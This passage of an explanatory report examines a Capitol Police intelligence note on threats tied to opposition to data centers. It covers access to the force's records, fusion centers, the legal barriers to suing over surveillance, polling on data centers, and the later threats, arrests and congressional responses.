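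This law requires the Board's approval to release security information to "another entity," and its main clause has no exception for other police forces. If the data center note is security information, the Board should have approved sending it to fusion centers, perhaps through a general order covering all such notes. If the force decided that the note wasn't sensitive enough to need approval, it would have a harder time using the same law to keep it from the public.

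### Attempts to open the records

In June 2020, during the national protests over policing, no member of the committees that oversee the Capitol Police said FOIA should cover the force, according to Roll Call's *Capitol Police, a department shrouded in secrecy* (2020). After January 6, a few members talked about extending the act to the force, but Congress hasn't done it.

Appropriators took a milder step, telling the force to write a records policy that "follows the spirit of the Freedom of Information Act." According to First Branch Forecast's *The Capitol Police Should Issue FOIA-like Regs* (2021), the force still had not done so eighteen months later. The advocacy group Demand Progress Education Fund drafted model rules for such a policy.

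The force began taking requests under its own voluntary policy on February 1, 2024. If a document contains any security information, the force withholds the whole document instead of blacking out the sensitive parts, even if the rest is harmless, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025).

It's hard to tell how well the policy works. In *US Capitol Police FOIA-Like Requests* (2024), Morisy asked for the force's log of requests received, and the result was "No Responsive Documents." MuckRock, a website that helps people file requests, lists 24 to the Capitol Police, 21 of them rejected, though that count doesn't separate requests under the new policy from hopeless ones under FOIA. In September 2025, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington used the policy to ask about President Trump's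 deployment of Capitol Police officers in the city (*Expedited Records Request*, 2025).

A lawsuit may achieve more. Three weeks after the January 6 attack, the investigative reporter Jason Leopold asked the Capitol Police for its written directives, and its lawyer replied that they weren't public records. Leopold sued under the common law right of access, a judge-made rule older than FOIA. A court applying it first decides whether a document is a public record and then weighs the public's interest in seeing it against the government's interest in keeping it secret.

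Leopold narrowed his request to 101 directives. The force said 65 of them contained security information. In May 2024 the appeals court ruled that the other 36 were public records, because they set official policy and officers can face discipline for breaking them. Leopold still lost because he hadn't shown that the force had a clear duty to release them, with no discretion to refuse.

He sued again in 2025, with more success. In March 2026, District Judge Howell let the case go forward on 100 of the directives; he already had the other one (Howell, 2026, *Memorandum Opinion*). She reasoned that once a court finds that the public interest outweighs secrecy, the chief has no discretion left. She also concluded that the duty to disclose can include blacking out security information and releasing the rest, though the force's policy rules that out. She didn't order any release, and she noted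 that the appeals court has never forced a legislative body to give up records under this rule.

Even a complete victory for Leopold might not help someone who wants the data center note. The appeals court's definition of a public record excludes papers that are "preliminary, advisory" or lead to no official action, and a forecast that concerns may increase sounds advisory. A requester could reply that the force finished the note and sent it out under its own name. The force's lawyers have taken a narrow view of what counts as a public record before. In *Second declaration of Capitol Police legal counsel in Judicial Watch lawsuit*, Joyce wrote that he had found no public records among 271 emails, most of them duplicates, from the first ten days of January 2021.

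The directives might be more useful than the note, because they could show what analysts are allowed to search for and keep. But Leopold asked for the directives in effect on January 6, 2021, three years before the bureau existed, so someone would have to request the current ones.

### What changes when a note reaches a fusion center

When a fusion center has a copy of a note, the public records law of the center's state may apply to that copy. These laws vary, and many let police withhold intelligence or investigative files, but Reason got another Capitol Police assessment through New Mexico's law. The 2004 secrecy law restricts release "by the Capitol Police," and its main clause doesn't mention what recipients may do.

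The Supreme Court ruled in *McBurney v. Young* (2013) that a state can limit its records law to its own citizens, so a reporter from elsewhere may need help from a citizen of that state. Howell also noted that the appeals court in Washington has never decided whether the common law right applies to state police.

A requester could also request the note from the FBI or Homeland Security, since both have staff in fusion centers and FOIA applies to their records. If either agency has a copy, access could depend on whether Congress clearly showed that it intended to keep control of the document, according to the Congressional Research Service. Even if FOIA covers the note, the agency could claim one of the law's exemptions for law enforcement records.

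A separate federal rule, 28 CFR Part 23, limits what police can put in shared criminal intelligence systems that receive certain Justice Department funding. Police need reasonable suspicion that a person or group is involved in crime before storing intelligence about them. They can't keep information on anyone's political views or associations unless it directly relates to criminal conduct and they have that same suspicion. They must review each entry within five years and delete it if it no longer qualifies.

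This rule is designed for files on suspects, so it mostly doesn't cover a general bulletin about a trend. The note's passages on why people dislike data centers aren't about any particular suspect. The note names Seth Pendley, but his conviction easily justifies an entry on him. Entries based on the two social media posts would be harder to justify. If the note included usernames and a fusion center copied them into a criminal intelligence database, the center would need reasonable suspicion about each user. It would struggle to show that for the user who posted about the Senate, since the bureau itself didn't consider that post actionable.

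But an officer who keeps the note in an email folder probably isn't running a criminal intelligence system. Police therefore face stricter rules for a database entry on a suspected bomber than for a bulletin quoting people they don't suspect of a crime.

*Ending Fusion Center Abuses* (2022), from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, gives examples of what can go wrong at the centers. Analysts in Austin, Texas, wrote intelligence reports on a Juneteenth celebration and a meditation circle. Northern California's center sent bulletins about Black Lives Matter rallies to about 14,000 officers without any specific threat information. The institute campaigns for tighter limits and chose bad cases, so these examples don't show what the centers usually do. Its claim that no federal body accepts responsibility for overseeing the centers is harder to dismiss.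 The institute wants Congress to create a special inspector general for the whole network.

Its Oregon example is the closest to a data center dispute. Opponents of a $10 billion gas pipeline and export terminal sued over surveillance by the state's fusion center. In emails that the Guardian obtained, a sheriff's office reported tracking rally attendance for the center despite a "lack of criminal nexus." The opponents also alleged that the pipeline company paid for an entire unit in the sheriff's office. Data center developers also have an interest in knowing what their opponents plan, but nobody has reported that a developer received the bureau's note.

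### Why it is hard to sue

To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which means a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can fix. Fear of surveillance alone usually doesn't count as a real injury.

The leading case is *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). After the riots of the late 1960s, the Army collected information on civilians' political activity, much of it from newspapers and public meetings. Activists sued, arguing that the program discouraged people from speaking. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that they couldn't sue over a "subjective 'chill'" without showing a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one. The Army's sources were mostly public, like the bureau's, so the decision is a serious obstacle to a lawsuit by anyone who stopped posting about data centers because police might be reading.

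The court was also strict about standing in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a law that allowed the government to intercept foreigners' communications. The plaintiffs talked to people abroad who were likely targets, and some had paid to travel so they could speak in person. They had no proof that anyone had listened to them, and the program was secret. The justices held, again 5 to 4, that a future injury had to be "certainly impending" and that the plaintiffs couldn't create standing by spending money on precautions.

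A critic of data centers who wanted to sue would also need evidence of what the bureau did to them, but most of that evidence is in files they have no right to see.

Leaks can provide the evidence people need to sue. In *Hassan v. City of New York* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed Muslims in New Jersey to sue over a New York police surveillance program that journalists had exposed. They claimed that the police had singled them out because of their religion, and the court accepted unequal treatment as an injury in itself. An opponent of data centers would be in a similar position if a document showed that police watched people only because of their views. The case would be stronger if an employer or the police had acted on it.

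The two people whose posts the bureau copied are best placed to sue, because they could recognize their own words. But nobody has reported that anything happened to them as a result. Damages would be especially hard to win. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let a man sue a Border Patrol agent for damages over alleged retaliation against his speech, and it left very little room for similar claims against other federal officers. A court order to stop a practice or delete a record would be a more realistic goal.

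### Reactions to the story

Boguslaw and Klippenstein include no comment from the Capitol Police on the note and don't say whether they asked for one. They quote Manger's boast about the bureau, but it was already a year old.

The November 2026 elections could matter more than any statement, because they gave Democrats control of both chambers, and the power to subpoena, from January 3, 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the technology inquiries that lawmakers say they want. Its entries from November 23 to December 1 include Nvidia, Google and Homeland Security's contractors, but not the Capitol Police note.

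The closest thing to a challenge is a letter from Representative Delia Ramirez of Illinois and 26 other House Democrats to 12 companies that sell technology to Homeland Security. Ramirez wants to lead the Homeland Security Committee's oversight panel. That committee doesn't supervise the Capitol Police, but it could look into Homeland Security's support for fusion centers and what those centers do with notes like this one. The House Administration Committee is the more obvious one to question the bureau, but it could do so in private, and the public might never find out.

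### How much secrecy does the work need?

In a court filing, the U.S. Capitol Police (2021) argued that disclosure could reveal its security methods and responses, harm investigations and make officials less willing to share information with one another. For example, someone planning to attack a senator could benefit from knowing which phrases trigger a search and how long officers take to respond. Secrecy can also protect people who have done nothing wrong, many of whom would be embarrassed if the force published every report about a strange email.

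These reasons apply to some documents much better than others. The force labeled its directives on retrieving archived video and on car chases as security information, even though it had released versions of both in earlier lawsuits. The Board put the same label on every report by the inspector general, whose office now publishes some of them. This suggests that the force has used the label too freely. The force's argument is also weaker for a note it has already sent to police around the country, since each recipient makes a leak more likely.

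The inspector general or GAO could review the bureau's work without publishing its search terms. Either could read the terms, check a sample of the posts that analysts copied, and report whether the analysts were looking for violence or for criticism. A reviewer could also find out whether the bureau deletes posts that lead to no case. Publishing that answer would let people who argue about data centers online know how long the police keep their posts, and would reveal almost nothing to an attacker.

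## Did the evidence justify the warning?

The bureau warned that people angry about data centers had already attacked or threatened others, that opposition would continue, and that this would increase "potential concerns for public officials." The first two claims were true when the bureau wrote the note. The third was a reasonable thing to tell a town's police chief in April 2026, but the bureau had almost no evidence that it applied to Congress.

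### Had people already turned to threats and violence?

The shooting at Ron Gibson's house is probably enough to support the first claim, even though nobody knows who fired the shots. Other cases occurred that month, though the bureau may have finished the note before some of them. On April 22, workers fled an Amazon data center site in Manassas, Virginia, after someone left a handwritten note claiming that more than ten homemade bombs would explode within half an hour, according to World Journal's *反對數據中心抗議行動升溫 暴力恐嚇與官員死亡威脅頻傳*, a Chinese-language summary of a CNN investigation from October. Police searched the site with dogs and found nothing. Also in April, a bomb threat in a portable toilet led thousands of workers to leave a site in Eagle Mountain, Utah. The same thing happened there a month later.

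These bomb threats are weaker evidence than they look because police haven't found a suspect in the Utah or Virginia cases, or in similar ones in Iowa and Maryland. Whoever left the notes could have hated data centers, but could also have been a worker who wanted the afternoon off.

Residents of Imperial County, California, were fighting a planned 950,000-square-foot data center next to a neighborhood, and deputies there arrested a man that month over alleged threats to a developer. KPBS reported that Dennis Morita, the city manager of Imperial, asked residents at a town hall to persuade anyone considering violence to take part peacefully instead. His city was suing over the project, so he had no obvious reason to make its opponents look dangerous.

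Some people online also approved of the Indianapolis shooting. A reporter for Heatmap News posted about it on X, and the most popular replies included one from a user who said they would vote to acquit the shooter and another calling for people to "make officials scared again." An analyst had good reason to notice this approval, even though applauding a shooting is very different from committing one.

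### Would opposition continue?

Later evidence supported the bureau's second claim. The research firm Data Center Watch found as much opposition in the first three months of 2026 as in all of 2025, and counted at least 75 delayed or canceled projects worth more than $130 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

The Gallup poll that Boguslaw and Klippenstein cited also supports the prediction, although it came out too late for the bureau to use. In March, Gallup asked adults nationwide about "construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence." Seventy-one percent opposed it (48 percent strongly and 23 percent somewhat), and 27 percent favored it (7 percent strongly and 20 percent somewhat). In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant, and opposition to such plants has never passed 63 percent since Gallup first asked in 2001, Jones noted.

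Most opponents gave practical reasons in the April follow-up. Half mentioned the resources data centers use, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent naming energy. About one in five mentioned effects on local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs, such as higher utility bills. Concerns about AI itself made up most of the remaining answers.

Majorities in both parties were opposed, though 56 percent of Democrats were strongly opposed compared with 39 percent of Republicans. Opposition was highest in the Midwest, at 76 percent, and lowest in the West, at 63 percent.

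Other polls found smaller majorities. Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cotton Alleges Chinese Influence Behind U.S. Data Center Backlash* (2026) cites an Ipsos poll in which 57 percent said they would oppose a data center in their own community and 64 percent opposed building AI data centers rapidly. NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of the nearly 1,600 adults in an Economist/YouGov poll opposed local construction. The exact number evidently depends on the pollster and the question, but most Americans don't want a data center nearby.

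### Why the polls don't identify dangerous people

A view that most of the country holds is almost useless for predicting who will be violent. Seventy-one percent of adults oppose having a data center nearby. Even if everyone who would attack someone over a data center is among them, a randomly chosen opponent is only about 1.4 times (1/0.71) as likely to be an attacker as a randomly chosen adult. If one adult in a million would attack, about 1.4 opponents in a million would.

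Looking only at people who are strongly opposed barely helps police identify attackers. Even if all the attackers are in that group, its members are only about 2.1 times (1/0.48) as likely to attack as people overall. Police would learn far more from finding out that someone had just bought ammunition and searched for a councilor's address than from any opinion about water or electricity.

The bureau's list of reasons for opposing data centers therefore can't have helped an officer identify a dangerous person. It could help a local department predict which meetings will be tense, but the department probably knew that already.

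### The case for warning about more danger

The bureau could argue that someone had just shot at an official's home, that threat assessment cases had risen sharply in 2025, and that its predecessor had failed to pass on what it knew before January 6. Someone could die if analysts leave out a real danger, while an unnecessary note takes officers a few minutes to read.

That argument is partly persuasive, but it would justify a note on almost any angry dispute. It also leaves out the harm to people whose lawful posts end up in police documents. The bureau needed some reason to think data centers were more dangerous than other unpopular projects.

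In November 2025 the Soufan Center, a research group that studies political violence, warned that online threats to sabotage data centers could produce "a new violent strand of extremism," according to the Miami Herald. Jordyn Abrams, a research fellow at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, said data centers had increasingly become a target for extremists with anti-technology, anti-government and environmental views, according to IBTimes UK's *Home of US Politician Supporting Data Centres Shot*. Colorado officials also warned police in an April bulletin that anarchists, environmental extremists and white supremacists, who normally oppose one another, could unite in hostility to technology.

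The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) summarizes a more detailed argument from Yannick Veilleux-Lepage's study for the CTC Sentinel, the Combating Terrorism Center's journal. AI is spreading quickly, and it is often hard to say who is responsible when an AI system makes a harmful decision, so angry people may look for someone else to blame. Technology executives are obvious targets, but they can pay for better security, so attackers may turn to people who are easier to reach, such as local officials. These officials have no bodyguards and are visibly responsible for decisions about particular buildings.

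This theory fits Gibson's situation well, but it doesn't explain the timing. The shooting at his house came four days before the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, so security added after the firebombing can't have diverted anyone to Gibson. Executives had earlier reasons to protect themselves, though, including the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024. Two attacks are too few to test the theory properly.

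The theory also applies more to councilors than to members of Congress. A senator is easier to recognize than a zoning official but usually has much less influence over whether a particular data center gets built.

### The case against it

The bureau had no open case involving Congress. It relied partly on Seth Pendley's old plot and on threats to a private executive. The grievances it listed are common in both parties.

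Opponents also had little reason to focus on Congress, because local governments were making most of the decisions. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, chairs the House committee that handles much of the legislation on data centers. Maranda McDaniel, who started a petition against data centers in his district, said that she and others had been working on county and city officials and hadn't dealt with his office (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026, *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home*). She is only one organizer, but focusing on local officials makes sense, since her county had the power to pause data center applications and used it.

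Wider data on threats to officials don't clearly support the bureau either. The *Threats and Harassment Dataset* (2026), from Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative, shows that threats and harassment against local officials fell from February to March, just before the note. But it recorded only 15 incidents for March, most with unknown or unclassified motives. Numbers that small can change a lot by chance, and March was too early to show any effect of the events in April.

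Two nonprofits, the Impact Project and the Public Service Alliance, found that local public servants had begun to receive more of the reported threats than federal ones (42 percent to 36 percent), according to HSToday's *Expanded Dataset on Threats to America's Public Servants Reveals Increasing Threats*. They count librarians and teachers as public servants. The comparison relies on news reports, so the percentages depend heavily on which threats reporters hear about. The Capitol Police opened several times as many cases in 2025 alone as there are news reports in the whole dataset. The percentages are still a reason to take threats to local officials as seriously as threats to Congress.

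The bureau could have given police a narrower and more useful warning that officials who publicly support a disputed project might face threats at home, especially around a vote. It could have added that it had no sign of the same danger to Congress.

### Threats and attacks after April

Threats against local officials continued. The cases below come from World Journal, Tom's Hardware and Gizmodo, and the last column gives what those outlets reported at the time.

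| When | Where | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Saline Township, Michigan | The treasurer described threats over a data center, including one to tar and feather her | She resigned |
| June | Salt Lake City, Utah | Prosecutors charged someone over messages about shooting local officials in the face | Charges include stalking and threats of violence |
| August | Marshall, Michigan | Police told council members of a credible death threat | No suspect identified |
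| August | Salix, Iowa | Facebook posts threatened the whole city government | Sheriff investigating |
| August | Westlake, Texas | After the town approved a large project, someone posted that it was time to use bullets on the council | No arrest reported |
| August | Minneapolis, Minnesota | Councilman Michael Rainville asked constituents to stop threatening him and his family | No arrest reported |

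In Box Elder County, Utah, a commissioner who had voted for a data center project said police were stationed outside his house. This is a serious case, and the bureau was right to expect something like it.

Not all of the threats fit the note's explanation. The threat in Marshall came nine days after the council passed a one-year pause on new data centers, a measure opponents across the country have sought. It is unclear which side the sender was on. NBC News found that city leaders were getting death threats however they voted, so opposition to data centers may not be behind every case.

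CNN reviewed more than 100 police reports from the past year and found dozens of threats connected to data centers. Very few led to violence, and the shooting at Gibson's house is the main exception. The threats still frightened people and took up hundreds of hours of police time.

The most useful study of online threats is The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), which covers July 2025 to July 2026. Automated and manual searches, mainly of X and Reddit, found hundreds of posts and comments with threatening language. If there were 900, that would be about two and a half a day across two enormous websites. The total includes harassment and posts that weren't credible. The largest group of direct violent threats was about infrastructure rather than people, and only a small minority mentioned council members, planning commissions or companies.

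According to the Soufan Center, overall discussion of data centers rose in April and stayed high, while threats came in bursts that faded. Tom's Hardware, by contrast, reported that threats had stayed elevated since April. The researchers may have missed a lot by concentrating on X and Reddit, because the posts in Salix and the alleged threats in Imperial County were on Facebook.

None of these sources gives a consistent monthly count of threats to officials over data centers from before the note until now, so it is hard to tell an increase in threats from an increase in reporting on them. NBC News, Scripps News and CNN all published broad accounts of the problem between August and October.

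Counting arrests wouldn't solve this, since police can arrest people who aren't dangerous. In Dixon, Illinois, police arrested a man who had organized a protest outside the home of a former state legislator who was promoting a data center site. He faces two felony charges, intimidation and stalking. A columnist for The Blaze, a conservative outlet, argued that police had produced no credible evidence that he planned violence. That is one side's argument, and no court ruling settles the matter, so anyone counting "data center arrests" would have to decide whether to include cases like his.

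### The alleged plot that included members of Congress

Only one publicly known case since April involves both a complaint about data centers and members of Congress as possible targets. In that case, prosecutors charged five men in June over an alleged plot to attack a UFC mixed martial arts event at the White House, using drones with explosives to drive people toward snipers. Eight men were under indictment by July, according to WVXU's *Ohio mom tipped off law enforcement to alleged UFC fight attack plot* (2026).

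The alleged plotters discussed assassinating several senators and representatives, according to the Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot*. They allegedly chose some of the lawmakers because they thought those lawmakers took money from pro-Israel lobbies. Tycen Proper, a 19-year-old defendant from Ohio, gave that reason for targeting Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, according to *What to know about plot to attack White House UFC event* (Lord and Gantert, 2026). He also allegedly sent the group pictures of four Republican lawmakers from West Virginia.

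The connection to data centers comes from Proper's mother. According to the complaint quoted in *19-year-old would-be attacker of UFC event sought to use drones* (Lybrand, Rabinowitz and Iyer, 2026), she told investigators that people in the online group complained about government corruption, the handling of the Jeffrey Epstein files and "data centers taking up all the water in communities." Lord and Gantert go a little further than she did by attributing the grievance about data centers to Proper himself, as does the Soufan Center by listing it among the plot's motives.

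The group's views combined antisemitism, anger at the government and conspiracy theories about child sacrifice, according to the Associated Press' *Authorities say they've disrupted planned drone, gun attack*. It was unclear how close the men came to carrying out an attack, and the charging documents didn't mention police finding any explosive drones.

This only weakly supports the bureau's forecast. Some people who allegedly wanted to kill lawmakers may also have been angry about data centers, but the known reason for choosing those lawmakers was Israel. Nothing public suggests that they were on the list because of a vote or bill about AI.

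Proper's case is also a poor argument for monitoring what critics of data centers post. His mother called the police because she was worried about his guns and the people he was talking to online. The more serious members had moved to encrypted chats, where an analyst searching public posts about water use wouldn't have seen their messages.

### Opposition at the ballot box

Lawful opposition grew far more visibly than violence did. The Soufan Center reported in July that New York had adopted the first statewide pause on very large data centers and that voters in Monterey Park, California, had permanently banned data centers in their city. By late August more than 500 local restrictions were in place, according to Tom's Hardware. In Guthrie's district, two counties passed one-year pauses and a third rejected a project after 3,000 people signed a petition.

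The movement also had supporters in both parties as the midterms approached, as *Polarized America united around one issue* (Weissert and Bryan, 2026) described. Kasey Hatch, who lives near a data center in Loudoun County, Virginia, told NPR that she and her staunchly Republican cousin had never agreed on politics until they talked about data centers. In the same county, one Democratic supervisor is running against another in next year's primary, partly over data centers.

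Chris Borick, a political scientist at Lehigh University, told NPR that anyone in power who has to deal with data centers has "a target" on their back. He meant that people might vote them out of office.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but that doesn't show how much data centers mattered, because voters had many other reasons to choose a party and neither party has a single position on them. Local contests are easier to interpret. In Indianapolis, opponents of data centers are now backing campaigns against council members who supported them, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026). Organizers with the Black Church Coalition had warned Gibson and others in April to expect a fight at election time.

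This doesn't make the bureau's forecast wrong, since a movement can win hundreds of votes and still include a few violent people. The movement's success might even reduce violence by giving angry residents a better way to get what they want. The Soufan Center warned of the opposite in May, saying local elections could become a "pressure cooker" for attacks on candidates who support data centers. It is too early to know which effect is stronger, but most opponents have chosen meetings, petitions and votes.

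### Did the note influence lawmakers?

There is no public sign that the evidence justified the warning. Members of Congress often talked about AI and data centers in 2026, but their known statements rely on sources other than the note.

At a House roundtable in April, Representative Dave Min, a California Democrat, said he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress didn't deal with AI's effects, the Associated Press reported. He didn't mention threats to officials. In May, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, brought to a hearing a jar of brown water from Georgia, where residents had blamed the construction of a Meta data center for contaminating their supply. She and Senator Bernie Sanders want a national pause on data center construction, so data center opponents have allies in Congress as well as possible targets.

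The closest thing to a security response was a June 4 letter in which Guthrie and two other House Republicans, John Joyce and Bob Latta, asked the FBI to investigate whether foreign influence campaigns were behind opposition to data centers. The letter came one week after the story about the note, but it relied on reports by two advocacy groups, Power The Future and the Bitcoin Policy Institute, according to *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026). It was also about propaganda rather than the threats and attacks described in the note.

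Six days later, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, made a similar request to the Justice Department. He alleged that a network of nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American living in Shanghai, had sent money to groups opposing data centers. Sanders replied that Cotton should talk to people in small Republican towns who were unhappy about their electricity bills.

Neither Republican attributed local opposition entirely to foreign influence. Cotton accepted that Americans had "valid concerns," and Guthrie said of data centers and AI, "You should be anxious about it." Josh Levi, who runs the industry group Data Center Coalition, thought some foreign influence was likely but said there was also "organic opposition in communities." The FBI would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, according to The Western Journal's *Congressmen Allege 'Foreign Influence Campaigns'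 Are Behind Data Center Revolt*.
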